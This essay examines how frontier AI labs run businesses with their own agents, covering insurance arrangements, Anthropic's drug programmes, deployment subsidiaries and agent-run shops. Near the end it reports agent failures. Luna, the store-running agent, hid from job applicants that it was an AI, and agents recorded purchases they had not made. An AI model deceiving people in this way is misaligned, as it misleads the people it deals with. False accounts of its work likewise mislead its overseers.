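# AI Labs That Run Their Own Businesses with AI Agents

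## Selling a model, selling a tool and running the business

A lab-run business is one that an AI developer operates itself in an ordinary industry, such as insurance or accounting, using its own AI models to do much of the work. In insurance, for example, the developer sells insurance rather than software for insurers.

Most AI developers earn their money in other ways. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, described the company's income as a mix of subscriptions, advertising and commerce, and usage charges to businesses that build on its models. Friar expected licensing and fees linked to results to come later. Others have imagined developers starting businesses of their own. Bayesian Investor's blog post *A Business Model for AI* (2025) sketched developers that hold back their strongest models and use them "as employees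 of the startups that they create". The essay *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* imagines developers building "companies within the company".

Descriptions like these are ambiguous. A developer that sells a bookkeeping app is also "in accounting" in a loose sense, so the terms need to be defined first.

### Terms

A frontier lab, or lab for short, is a company that develops general-purpose AI models at or near the best available performance. California's lawmakers wanted a definition that a court could apply, so they based theirs on computing power. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The two definitions cover mostly the same companies, though a firm could use that much computing power and still produce a mediocre model.

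An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as software, email or payment accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes agents as pursuing goals, which users often state in ordinary language, with tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act on the systems they connect to. For example, a chatbot can draft a letter refusing an insurance claim, while an agent can also send the letter and close the file. An agent workforce is a set of agents that together do most of the work a business's employees would otherwise do.

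Model access is the right to send requests to a lab's model, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software call another's. The lab bills by use, normally per token, which is a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word.

Economists call the market for the model itself upstream, and the markets where firms use the model to make something else downstream. Forward integration is when a supplier enters its customers' market. For example, if a flour mill opens a bakery, the other bakers in town who buy its flour now also compete with it.

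### Four questions

Any insurer that uses a lab's model could advertise "AI-run claims", so the label settles nothing. Four questions do better:

- Who instructs the agents, in the sense of setting their goals and limits and being able to stop them?
- Who holds the contract with the final customer, meaning the person who pays for the downstream product?
- Who keeps the profit or loss?
- Who sees the work, step by step, and not only its result?

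In a lab-run business, the lab is the answer to the first three questions. The definition does not include the fourth, but its answer usually follows from the others.

### One insurance claim, five arrangements

Suppose a driver's parked car is hit and the driver calls the insurer. Someone has to take the report, check that the policy covers the damage, estimate the repair, set money aside and pay or refuse. The driver, as policyholder, is the final customer throughout. The insurer's result, leaving out investment income and tax, is roughly

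R = P − L − H − F

where P is the premiums it collects, L the losses it pays on claims, H its own cost of handling them and F whatever it pays an AI lab.

The simplest arrangement is metered model access, in which the insurer builds its own claims agent and pays the lab by the token. Travelers, a large American insurer, does roughly this. OpenAI's customer story (2026) describes a voice assistant that Travelers built on OpenAI's API and connected to its own claims systems. The assistant answers questions about the policy, gathers the details of an accident and submits the claim. Travelers launched it in eight states and expanded it countrywide within two months, and 85–90% of customers who use it now complete their filing that way. This figure doesn't measure whether claims are settled correctly. Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026)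 reports that callers can ask for a human specialist at any point.

Travelers decides what this agent may do, owes the policyholder the money and keeps R. OpenAI earns F, which depends on how much text or speech the model processes, whether or not the claim was honest. Travelers can review the whole file. OpenAI's servers handle the requests, and its contract with Travelers governs what it may keep or study. Even this case is not clear-cut, since Travelers announced the assistant as "developed with OpenAI", which suggests that OpenAI did more than charge for the use of its model.

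The lab can also sell its own finished application. A claims adjuster at the insurer would then open the lab's software, give it a file and read its estimate. The adjuster chooses the task and accepts or rejects the answer, but the lab has already written part of the agent's instructions, including its default behaviour and what it will refuse. F becomes a subscription, while the insurer still holds the policy and keeps R. Because the lab designs the whole tool, it can learn more about how adjusters work, within the limits of the contract.

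This arrangement does not cross the line that Sequoia Capital's *Services* draws: "A copilot sells the tool. An autopilot sells the work." In Sequoia's example, a company pays $10,000 a year for bookkeeping software and $120,000 for the accountant who uses it to close the books. Sequoia is a venture investor looking for autopilot startups, so its enthusiasm for them should be treated with caution, but the distinction is sound regardless.

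A third option is for the lab to send engineers to work inside the insurer. They find the steps in claims handling where agents would help most and connect the model to policy records and payment systems. OpenAI has set up a subsidiary for this work, the OpenAI Deployment Company. According to its launch announcement (OpenAI, 2026), a typical engagement starts with a diagnosis of where AI could add most value. The subsidiary then chooses a few workflows with the client's managers, and builds, tests and deploys the system. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported that the unit had hundreds of engineers and that consulting firms used to do this kind of work.

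It is harder to say here who instructs the agents. On its page for large customers, OpenAI describes its engineers and the client's team running agents together, so that the client's team can "own and extend" them "over time". The lab's staff therefore share control for a while, and the insurer should eventually take over. The contract with the driver and the result R stay where they were. The biggest change is in who sees the work, because the lab's employees now sit in the claims department and watch how it makes decisions.

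Under the fourth arrangement, the lab's fee depends on the client's results. Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product* defines this as charging customers only when the agent completes a defined task or achieves a result specified in the contract. OpenAI has begun offering this to some major customers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. A lab could combine this payment method with any of the arrangements above. It shifts some risk to the vendor, which absorbs the cost of failed attempts that a customer paying by the token would otherwise cover, as TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* explains.

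A lab that charges by result takes on only a small part of its customer's risk. The software firm Intercom charges $0.99 for each customer support conversation its agent resolves, according to TNW. At a similar price, a lab might earn about a dollar for each insurance claim its agent files without human help. The insurer Travelers paid more than $23 billion on more than 1.5 million claims in 2025, according to OpenAI, or about $15,000 a claim across all its lines. If the agent fails to file a claim, the lab loses its dollar and what it spent on computing. If the agent files a claim for a staged accident and the insurer pays it, the insurer loses about $15,000 and the lab still collects its dollar. A contract could tie the fee to a better measure, such as the accuracy of the final payment, but both sides would have to agree on what accuracy means. That is hard for work with many steps, which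 may be why these fees caught on first in customer support, where a resolved conversation is fairly easy to recognise.

In a lab-run insurance business, which is hypothetical, the lab owns the insurer and sells the driver the policy. Its agents take the call, read the policy, estimate the repair and send the money, under instructions that the lab wrote and can change overnight. F drops out of the calculation because the lab would be paying itself, and the cost of computing replaces it. The lab collects the premiums and pays for the staged accident. The driver sees the decision on one claim, and an insurance regulator sees whatever the law entitles it to inspect. There is no client firm between the agents and the driver to keep its own copy of the file.

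| Arrangement | Who instructs the agents | Who contracts with the driver | Who keeps the insurance profit or loss | Who sees the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metered model access | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer; lab as far as its contract allows |
| Lab's own application | Insurer's staff, within limits set by the lab | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer; lab as far as its contract allows |
| Engineers inside the client | Both at first, then insurer | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer and the lab's engineers |
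| Fee tied to results | Depends on the arrangement underneath | Insurer | Insurer, with the lab bearing failed work | Both, at least enough to agree on the fee |
| Lab-run business | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab |

Many insurers pay outside firms, known as third-party administrators, to handle their claims. A lab could run one of these firms, which would fall between selling insurers a tool and running an insurer. Its agents would decide claims, but the driver's contract would still be with the insurer, and the insurer would still bear the loss. The lab would be running a claims administrator, with the insurer as its final customer, rather than an insurance company.

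### Hard cases

Latent Space's *The Agent Labs Thesis* separates "model labs", which mainly sell models, from "agent labs", which mainly sell agents, and puts Claude Code, a coding assistant made by the lab Anthropic, in a mixed class of agent labs inside model labs. On the four questions, Claude Code is the lab's own application rather than a lab-run business. Programmers tell it what to write, and their employers sell the resulting software and keep the proceeds. The answers would change if Anthropic took orders for finished programs and had its agents deliver them. Claude Code is still a case of forward integration, because it competes with Cursor, a coding tool that runs largely on Anthropic's models and that Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes as one of Anthropic's best customers. A lab can therefore start competing with its customers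 well before it has a lab-run business.

Suppose a lab holds a minority stake in an accounting firm. The firm's partners direct the agents and sign the client contracts, and the lab receives a proportional share of the profit. This arrangement fails the test on the first two questions and mostly on the third. The nearest real case is OpenAI's stake in Thrive Holdings, which buys and builds accounting and IT services firms. *OpenAI takes stake in Thrive Holdings in latest enterprise AI push* (Lamba and Hu, 2025) reports that OpenAI paid with a dedicated research team and other resources instead of money. In its own announcement, OpenAI (2025) said it would place research, product and engineering teams inside Thrive's companies, but it did not give the size of the stake. If those teams came to run the agents day to day, the answer to the first question would start to change, even if OpenAI's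 stake stayed the same.

When a subsidiary uses its parent's model, it makes sense to look past its legal form and ask who controls it. California similarly defines an affiliate as a person or company that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. A wholly owned insurer that runs on its parent lab's model is a lab-run business, even if the lab's name isn't on the policies. But control alone doesn't make a subsidiary a lab-run business. OpenAI controls the Deployment Company and owns most of it, but the company sells help with building agents, which its clients then direct.

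A lab-run business can have human staff and agent managers. At a car insurer, for example, people might inspect the damaged cars while agents assign the inspections, set the payouts and write the work schedules. This is a lab-run business if the lab sets the agents' goals, sells the policies and takes the profit or loss, since none of the four questions is about how many people are on the payroll. Whether it has a full agent workforce is a matter of degree, and probably not worth settling exactly.

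A lab that uses agents only for its own research is not running a business, because it has no final customer or downstream market. This is internal use, which means a lab's use of a model within its own operations, whether or not it has released the model. But if the lab sells a drug that its research agents designed, it has customers and is running a business. Trading with the lab's own money, the main example in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, is harder to classify because a trader has counterparties but no customers in the usual sense. It still makes sense to count trading as running a business, because the lab directs the agents, is responsible for every trade and takes all of the gain or loss.

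Internal use and lab-run businesses also overlap in law. California defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use or modification. Using a claims agent to talk to policyholders might meet that definition, but using one only in the back office probably would not, even if it decided every claim. The state's separate rules on internal use would then matter more.

Lab-run businesses raise three questions. What happens to firms that buy model access from a lab that also competes with them? Who is accountable when a lab's own agents harm someone? And can anyone outside the lab tell when its agents misbehave?

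## How far AI labs have moved into other industries

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's drug research is the clearest case of a frontier lab running a business in another industry, though it has nothing to sell yet. Most of the other ventures that look like lab-run businesses sell help with AI. The table sorts the main cases by the five arrangements.

| Case | What it does | Closest arrangement | Lab-run business? |
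|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own drug programmes | Develop treatments for rare muscle diseases | Lab-run business | Yes, but with no drug on the market |
| Anthropic's research partnerships | Help six other organisations develop medicines | Lab's own application, with the lab's scientists assisting | No |
| Isomorphic Labs | Discovers drugs for Alphabet, Google's parent | Lab-run business | Yes, if Alphabet counts as the lab |
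| OpenAI Deployment Company | Sends engineers into client firms | Engineers inside the client | No |
| Ode | Does the same for Anthropic and a group of investors | Engineers inside the client | No |
| Thrive Holdings | Owns accounting and IT firms, with OpenAI as a shareholder | Engineers inside the client, plus a share of the profit | No |
| Waymo | Runs Alphabet's driverless taxis | Lab-run business | Yes, though Waymo is not itself a frontier lab |
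| Macrohard | xAI's plan for a software company run by AI | Not settled | Not yet |

### Anthropic's move into drug research

Anthropic entered the life sciences as a supplier. In October 2025 it launched Claude for Life Sciences, which connected its existing model, Claude, to databases and software that biologists already use. Anthropic described its focus as "building the tools to allow researchers to make new discoveries", and said it wanted AI models to eventually make such discoveries autonomously. TipRanks contrasted Anthropic, which said it wanted to help scientists rather than replace them, with Isomorphic Labs, which was developing its own drugs. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, expected Claude to carry out some laboratory experiments one day, but called that "a bit further out" in Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process*.

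In April 2026 Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, an eight-month-old startup that had never shown a product in public. It paid just over $400 million, all in Anthropic stock, according to a letter about the deal cited in Newcomer's *Anthropic Buys Stealth Dimension-Backed Coefficient Bio in $400M+ Stock Deal* (2026). Coefficient had fewer than ten people, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup*, so the price was more than $40 million per employee. Nearly all the employees had done computational biology at the drugmaker Genentech. They had built a platform that let AI draft research plans, manage regulatory strategy and look for new drug candidates.

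The purchase was still consistent with selling tools rather than developing drugs. Orr Inbar, who runs a company that simulates clinical trials, told PharmaVoice after the deal that he did not expect Anthropic or OpenAI to launch their own drug programmes.

In June, Anthropic announced that it would start its own drug discovery programs. It planned to look for treatments for diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, and to concentrate on preclinical work, the research done before the first tests in people. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*, it made the announcement at the launch of Claude Science, a research application that it sells to drug companies and other customers. The audience included drugmakers that Anthropic might compete with.

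In September Reuters reported that Anthropic had built a wet lab (a laboratory for physical experiments) in the San Francisco Bay Area. Kauderer-Abrams confirmed the lab's existence in the story, which Ya Libnan republished as *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). He compared Anthropic's approach to that of most biotech companies, which do some experiments themselves and outsource others. A spokesperson later said that the lab was not specifically for drug discovery and declined to elaborate. That makes the lab weaker evidence of a drug business. One of Reuters' anonymous sources said that Anthropic wants Claude to direct laboratory robots with little human help, and a company could want a wet lab for that alone.

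### Mithril Medicine

On 27 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) that it had begun its own drug discovery, including programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Two of these came from Mithril Medicine, a company with one full-time employee. Anthropic had bought Mithril in July for an undisclosed sum, according to *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026) on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

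The one employee was Mithril's founder, Cody Tranbarger, a former biotech investor who started the company in 2025 with help from the venture firm Atlas Venture. Its two programmes concern LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy and alpha-dystroglycanopathy, inherited diseases that break the connection between muscle cells and the tissue around them. Mithril's proposed treatment is a bispecific antibody, a protein that can bind to two different targets. One end attaches to the muscle cell and the other to the surrounding tissue, linking the two.

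Tranbarger chose the research direction, made the plans and judged the results. Eleven outside laboratories did the experiments, and part-time scientific advisers helped. Claude did much of the remaining work. It helped coordinate the laboratories and plan experiments, organised the data and contracts, tracked progress and drafted emails. A small biotech company would normally hire operations staff and a few scientists to do this work.

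Mithril went from the idea to its first mouse results, for the LAMA2 disease, in under 18 months. Mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice and did about twice as well on some other measures of muscle force. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one in the highest-dose group. This is weak evidence that the drug improves survival, because if the highest-dose group also had eight mice and the drug had no effect, a difference at least this large in the drug's favour would still occur about one time in seven. The strength results are more encouraging, but they also come from one early mouse experiment.

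Tranbarger has joined Anthropic, where he continues both programmes and plans to start more. If the results hold up, Anthropic expects to be ready for human trials no earlier than the end of 2028, according to the Chinese reporter 龙 in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*. Human trials would go further than the preclinical work Anthropic described in June.

Even then, a sale would be years away. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, said at the June event that a finished drug candidate takes about twelve years to reach approval. He thought AI could cut that to seven or eight, mostly by shortening the time companies spend on information and operations, which is about 40% of the total. Animal tests and human trials would take nearly as long as before. Narasimhan put the success rate at 8% and thought it could reach 16%. At 8% each, two independent programmes would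 have about a 15% chance of producing at least one approved drug. Mithril's chance is probably lower, because neither of its two programmes has reached human trials and both rely on the same kind of antibody, so they could easily fail together.

Anthropic now directs Mithril's agents and bears its losses. Mithril has no customers because it has no drug to sell, so it is best described as a lab-run business that has not yet made a sale. If Anthropic later licenses the antibody to a drugmaker, as small biotech companies often do, the drugmaker will be its customer and patients will buy the drug from someone else.

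Whether Mithril has an agent workforce is more doubtful. It comes close if only its own employees are counted, since Claude did work that would have required several more of them. But people at eleven laboratories handled the cells and the mice, and their hours should count too. Mithril is probably better evidence that agents can replace a biotech company's office staff than that they can replace its scientists.

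### Who owns the drug and who does the work

In some of Anthropic's partnerships with other organisations, Claude did more of the science than it did at Mithril. Divergence Labs wants to treat food allergies by stripping an antibody called IgE off immune cells, where it sets off allergic reactions. Claude turned that goal into detailed specifications. It produced some 35,000 antibody designs in about a month, working almost autonomously. Early screening found 20 that could remove IgE from the cells, and three of those outperformed the standard drug.

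Another partner, BigHat Biosciences, combines AI with an automated laboratory. It tested about 1,010 variants of its molecules in roughly ten weeks, and the best of them bound its target more than ten times as strongly as before. Partway through, Claude and the researchers reexamined the raw data and changed the measurements and the experimental plan.

Neither Divergence nor BigHat is a lab-run business. They own their projects, decide what to do with the results, and will have to cover the losses if a trial fails. Anthropic supplies the model and its own scientists' time. The amount of work agents do therefore doesn't determine whether a lab owns the business. A drug company could let a lab's agents do most of its research and remain independent, and people could still do nearly all the work at a drug company that a lab owns.

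Some of the partnerships may become harder to classify. The Column Group, an investment firm, is working with Anthropic on a new company called Pleiades, which would run many difficult drug projects with a small team. So far they have built a tool that helps assess which biological targets are worth pursuing, and have tried it on 45 target-disease pairs. If Anthropic's agents later ran the projects day to day, Pleiades would be much like Mithril, except that someone other than Anthropic would keep the profit.

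### Why Anthropic started its own programmes

Anthropic gives two main reasons for developing drugs itself. The first is its mission. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that the company sees the life sciences as by far its biggest opportunity to benefit the world, and it says its programmes will work in areas where ordinary drug companies see too little profit. The second is that Anthropic expects to learn from the experience how to build better models and tools for the rest of the industry.

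These reasons imply different kinds of business. If the aim is to treat neglected diseases, the programmes could be worth running at a loss for a long time. If the aim is to learn, the programmes are partly product development for Claude, and Anthropic could get most of what it wants without selling a drug. Speed is also a factor, as Kauderer-Abrams said Anthropic could do some things "much faster in our own hands".

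Outsiders have suggested more commercial motives. Inbar thought that large AI companies were turning to the life sciences partly to justify valuations that ran ahead of their revenue. MedCity News (2026) pointed out that a big new group of pharmaceutical customers would help Anthropic's pitch to stock market investors. That motive explains Claude Science better than it explains a treatment for a very rare disease. One of Reuters' anonymous sources gave a reason closer to public relations, saying that Anthropic wanted to make progress against disease before its staff and the public lost faith that AI was worth its costs. Anthropic eventually wants Claude to run drug development from end to end, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

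Anthropic's overlap with its customers is already large. PharmaVoice lists AstraZeneca, Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and Genmab as clients for Claude for Life Sciences. Novo also signed up for Claude Science in September 2026 (Jensen, *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*, 2026). Bristol Myers Squibb uses Claude to plan clinical trials and is one of the six research partners. Narasimhan runs Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board.

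For now Anthropic competes with these companies only slightly, since it has chosen diseases that large drugmakers mostly leave alone. eMarketer's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* described Anthropic as a possible threat to drugmakers but called it far too early for sweeping conclusions. Anthropic could change its focus, though, and what it learns from making bispecific antibodies for a rare muscle disease could also be useful for a common disease. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic already has a trust problem with customers, who may worry about what it learns from their work.

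Isomorphic Labs shows how slow the drug business can be, even for a well-funded company with a head start. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, founded it with Alphabet to apply AI to drug discovery. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is among the best-known achievements of AI in biology. The Next Web wrote in April that Isomorphic's drug candidates were entering clinical trials, but Reuters reported in September that the company, after years of work to reach the clinic, had pushed that goal back to the end of 2026. Alphabet controls both Isomorphic and DeepMind, so it makes sense to count Isomorphic as a lab-run business, and Alphabet had one well before Anthropic did.

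### Engineers inside client firms

OpenAI and Anthropic have put far more money into service companies than Anthropic is known to have spent on Mithril. These companies employ forward deployed engineers. Orosz, in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (2025), defines them as engineers who alternate between working inside customers' teams and working on the supplier's product. The software company Palantir made the role famous.

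The OpenAI Deployment Company has raised $4 billion from investors led by the private equity firm TPG, and OpenAI keeps a controlling stake. It began in May 2026 by buying Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers. Its second acquisition, Northslope, which Dina covered in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (2026), brought the total to several hundred engineers. 赵 cites the Wall Street Journal for these details in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”* and adds that the company was still choosing its first clients.

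OpenAI's earlier work for the Spanish bank BBVA suggests what those clients will buy. BBVA's staff had spent months on a credit-risk analysis tool when an OpenAI engineer proposed a design in which one set of agents checks the others' output. The tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. BBVA still makes the loans and loses money if the tool rates a bad borrower as safe. At 80% accuracy, that must happen fairly often unless someone checks the results.

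Ode is Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Deployment Company. Anthropic formed it with the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman as part of a $1.5 billion joint venture, and each of the three is putting in about $300 million, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that also draws on the Wall Street Journal. Other backers include Apollo, General Atlantic and Goldman Sachs. Ode bought the startup Fractional AI in May and has a senior engineering team of about 160. If ownership is proportional to investment, Anthropic holds about a fifth of the venture, a much weaker position than OpenAI's in the Deployment Company.

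Neither company has an agent workforce in the sense used here. Clients pay for human engineers, and the agents those engineers build work for the client. Growth also depends on hiring. OpenAI usually places between one and five engineers with a client, so a firm with 300 engineers could serve 100 clients at a time if it assigned three to each. To serve another 100, it would have to hire 300 more engineers, whereas a business with an agent workforce would mostly need more computing power.

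The labs need many people to install AI systems in other companies. Arnaud Fournier, the Deployment Company's chief technology officer, said that the gap between what models can do and what people use them for had never been so large. OpenAI would have little reason to buy consultancies if agents could learn how a bank works and reorganise its credit department on their own. OpenAI is also spending $150 million on a network of partners, including Boston Consulting Group, Bain and Accenture, to help sell and install its systems.

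Ode's investors come closer to running the businesses than the lab does. Blackstone and its peers own many companies that could become Ode's clients, and they would profit from both the service fees and any savings at those clients. Ode also plans to sell well beyond the companies its backers own. OpenAI similarly owns a stake in Thrive Holdings, so it gains if Thrive's accounting firms become more profitable, but it does not run them.

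### Waymo, a mature example

Waymo is an example of an AI developer that operates a service at scale. Its software drives the cars under rules that Waymo sets, and Waymo bears the profit or loss on the taxi service. In November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Google began the project in 2009 but did not open fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix until 2020.

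Google's first approach was closer to selling a tool. It tested a highway driving system that required a person to stay ready to take over. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that employees who tried it stopped paying attention, and that one fell asleep at the wheel. The company dropped the idea and concentrated on cars that need no human driver.

That explains why Waymo did not sell a driving aid, but it could still have licensed a finished driver to taxi firms and carmakers. The practical reason to run the service itself is probably control. A driverless car needs someone to charge it, clean it, rescue it when it gets stuck and decide which roads it may use. When Waymo's cars had trouble on freeways in November 2026, Waymo could pause driverless freeway rides nationwide on its own. If it had licensed the software to a dozen operators, it would have needed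 a contract that let it stop their cars and would have had to deal with their lost income.

Waymo shares part of its business with Uber. In 2025 it began offering its cars through Uber's app in Austin and Atlanta, where Uber is responsible for looking after the fleet. Riders there are Uber's customers as well as Waymo's passengers, so Waymo is partly running a service and partly supplying one to Uber.

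Waymo is only partly comparable to frontier labs because it built its software for one job and did not first spend years selling it to other taxi companies. A lab that enters insurance or drug development brings a general model that its new rivals may already depend on.

### Plans and rumours

Elon Musk announced Macrohard in August 2025 as a project of xAI, his AI lab, which is now part of SpaceX. The name is a joke about Microsoft. Musk argued that because software companies make no physical hardware themselves, AI should in principle be able to simulate one entirely. If Macrohard's agents wrote software and xAI sold it under its own name, Macrohard would be a lab-run business with an agent workforce, and a purer example than Mithril. If xAI instead sold agents that operate a client's computers, Macrohard would be another application, like Claude Code. Musk's announcement was consistent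 with either, and it described an ambition to imitate Microsoft, not yet a business with customers. Anthropic has gone further, on a very small scale, by letting Claude run a shop in its office in an experiment called Project Vend.

There is also a rumour that Safe Superintelligence, the lab that Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, uses its models to trade financial markets with its own money. If true, this would be a lab-run business that needs no sales staff. The lab set out to build superintelligence before selling any other product, and trading could earn it money in the meantime. This makes the rumour appealing but is not evidence that the lab is trading.

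## What agents do when they run a business

Mithril Medicine managed with one employee because Claude did most of its office work, but its founder still chose the research and judged the results. A lab that wants to run an insurer or a shop with very few people needs agents that can do more. The work includes individual tasks, such as finding a supplier or answering a complaint. Keeping the business going for months also requires remembering what it has ordered, promised and already tried. Finally, there are decisions about what the business should do, such as what to sell and when to give up on an idea.

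By late 2026, agents could complete many tasks well but were much less reliable at keeping an operation going. There is less evidence on whether they can decide what a business should do, and most of it is discouraging.

### Research tasks inside the labs

The best figures on how well agents complete tasks come from the labs' own research departments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The kind of work made a bigger difference than the length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the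 code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If researchers learn which tasks agents do badly and stop assigning them, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same. A business can choose tasks less freely, since an agent that runs a café has to order bread even if it does so badly.

These percentages also understate how much people help. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI had found earlier that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning was a small part of the agents' work.

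Claude's share of the work at Anthropic depends heavily on how it is measured. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. But *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude led only 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude is counted as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by how long they would take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). The two percentages come from different methods, so comparing them is only a rough guide, but the gap suggests that an agent can produce most of a company's output while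 people remain in charge of most of the work.

Agents may also be starting to influence what researchers work on. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind the company's GPT-6 Astra model. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce important insights. They also complained about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop".

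### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, began a more direct test called Project Vend, in which an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

Claudius chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over the messaging app Slack. Its instructions allowed it to sell more than ordinary snacks. It could search the web and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves and posed as its wholesaler. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

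The shop lost money. Claudius was decent at single tasks. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. But its commercial judgment was poor. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also bought a lot of tungsten cubes, which had become a fad among the staff, and sold them for less than it had paid.

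Claudius also failed to learn from its mistakes. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, it invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not explain what caused this behavior.

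Andon Labs acknowledged in its *Safety Report August 2025* that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in.

The second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described that December, went better. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, reminders, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering an item. Its inventory system now always showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and it rarely had a week with a loss.

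Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as Claudius's chief executive, set sales targets and rule on financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. The change may well have cost the shop money, because a refund gives up the whole price and a discount only part of it. Anthropic suspected that the business became profitable in spite of its chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

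Routine changes helped more. Anthropic required Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer, which raised its prices and made its promises more realistic. A separate agent for custom clothing also worked well, probably because its job was clearly different. Better prompts reduced the unwise discounts. Some of the improvement came simply from Anthropic's staff growing tired of haggling.

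A person still had to approve every purchase because Claudius had no way to pay for anything itself. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A similar pair of agents started with $1,000 in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters tried to trick them. The agents bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and the venture ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism.

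By June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that people could run the office vending machine much better than the agent did, as he told Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Petersson has an interest in the claim, and Andon Labs has since begun offering companies a platform for running themselves with agents. But he also said that agents do well with a single task and get overwhelmed by a hundred at once. When about 25 Fortune journalists sent another of his agents many orders at once, it lost track of several and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the event.

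### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs moved on to businesses with staff, landlords and customers from the general public. The first, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. An agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, manages it. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) calls Andon Labs an arm of Anthropic, but a Bloomberg report carried by Accounting Today describes it as a startup backed by the investor Y Combinator. If Bloomberg is right, the shop isn't a lab-run business, but it is still useful evidence of what a lab's agents can do.

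Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, obtained the permits, gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours. The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time Accounting Today published *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* in April. Luna calculated that it needed to make around $500 a day to break even. The lease costs about $250 a day, so rent makes up about half of that figure if Luna included it.

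Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, it did not tell some of them that it was an AI because it judged that disclosing it would hurt its chances of hiring them. One successful applicant negotiated his pay up from $21 an hour to $24. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the workers' wages even if Luna makes a bad decision.

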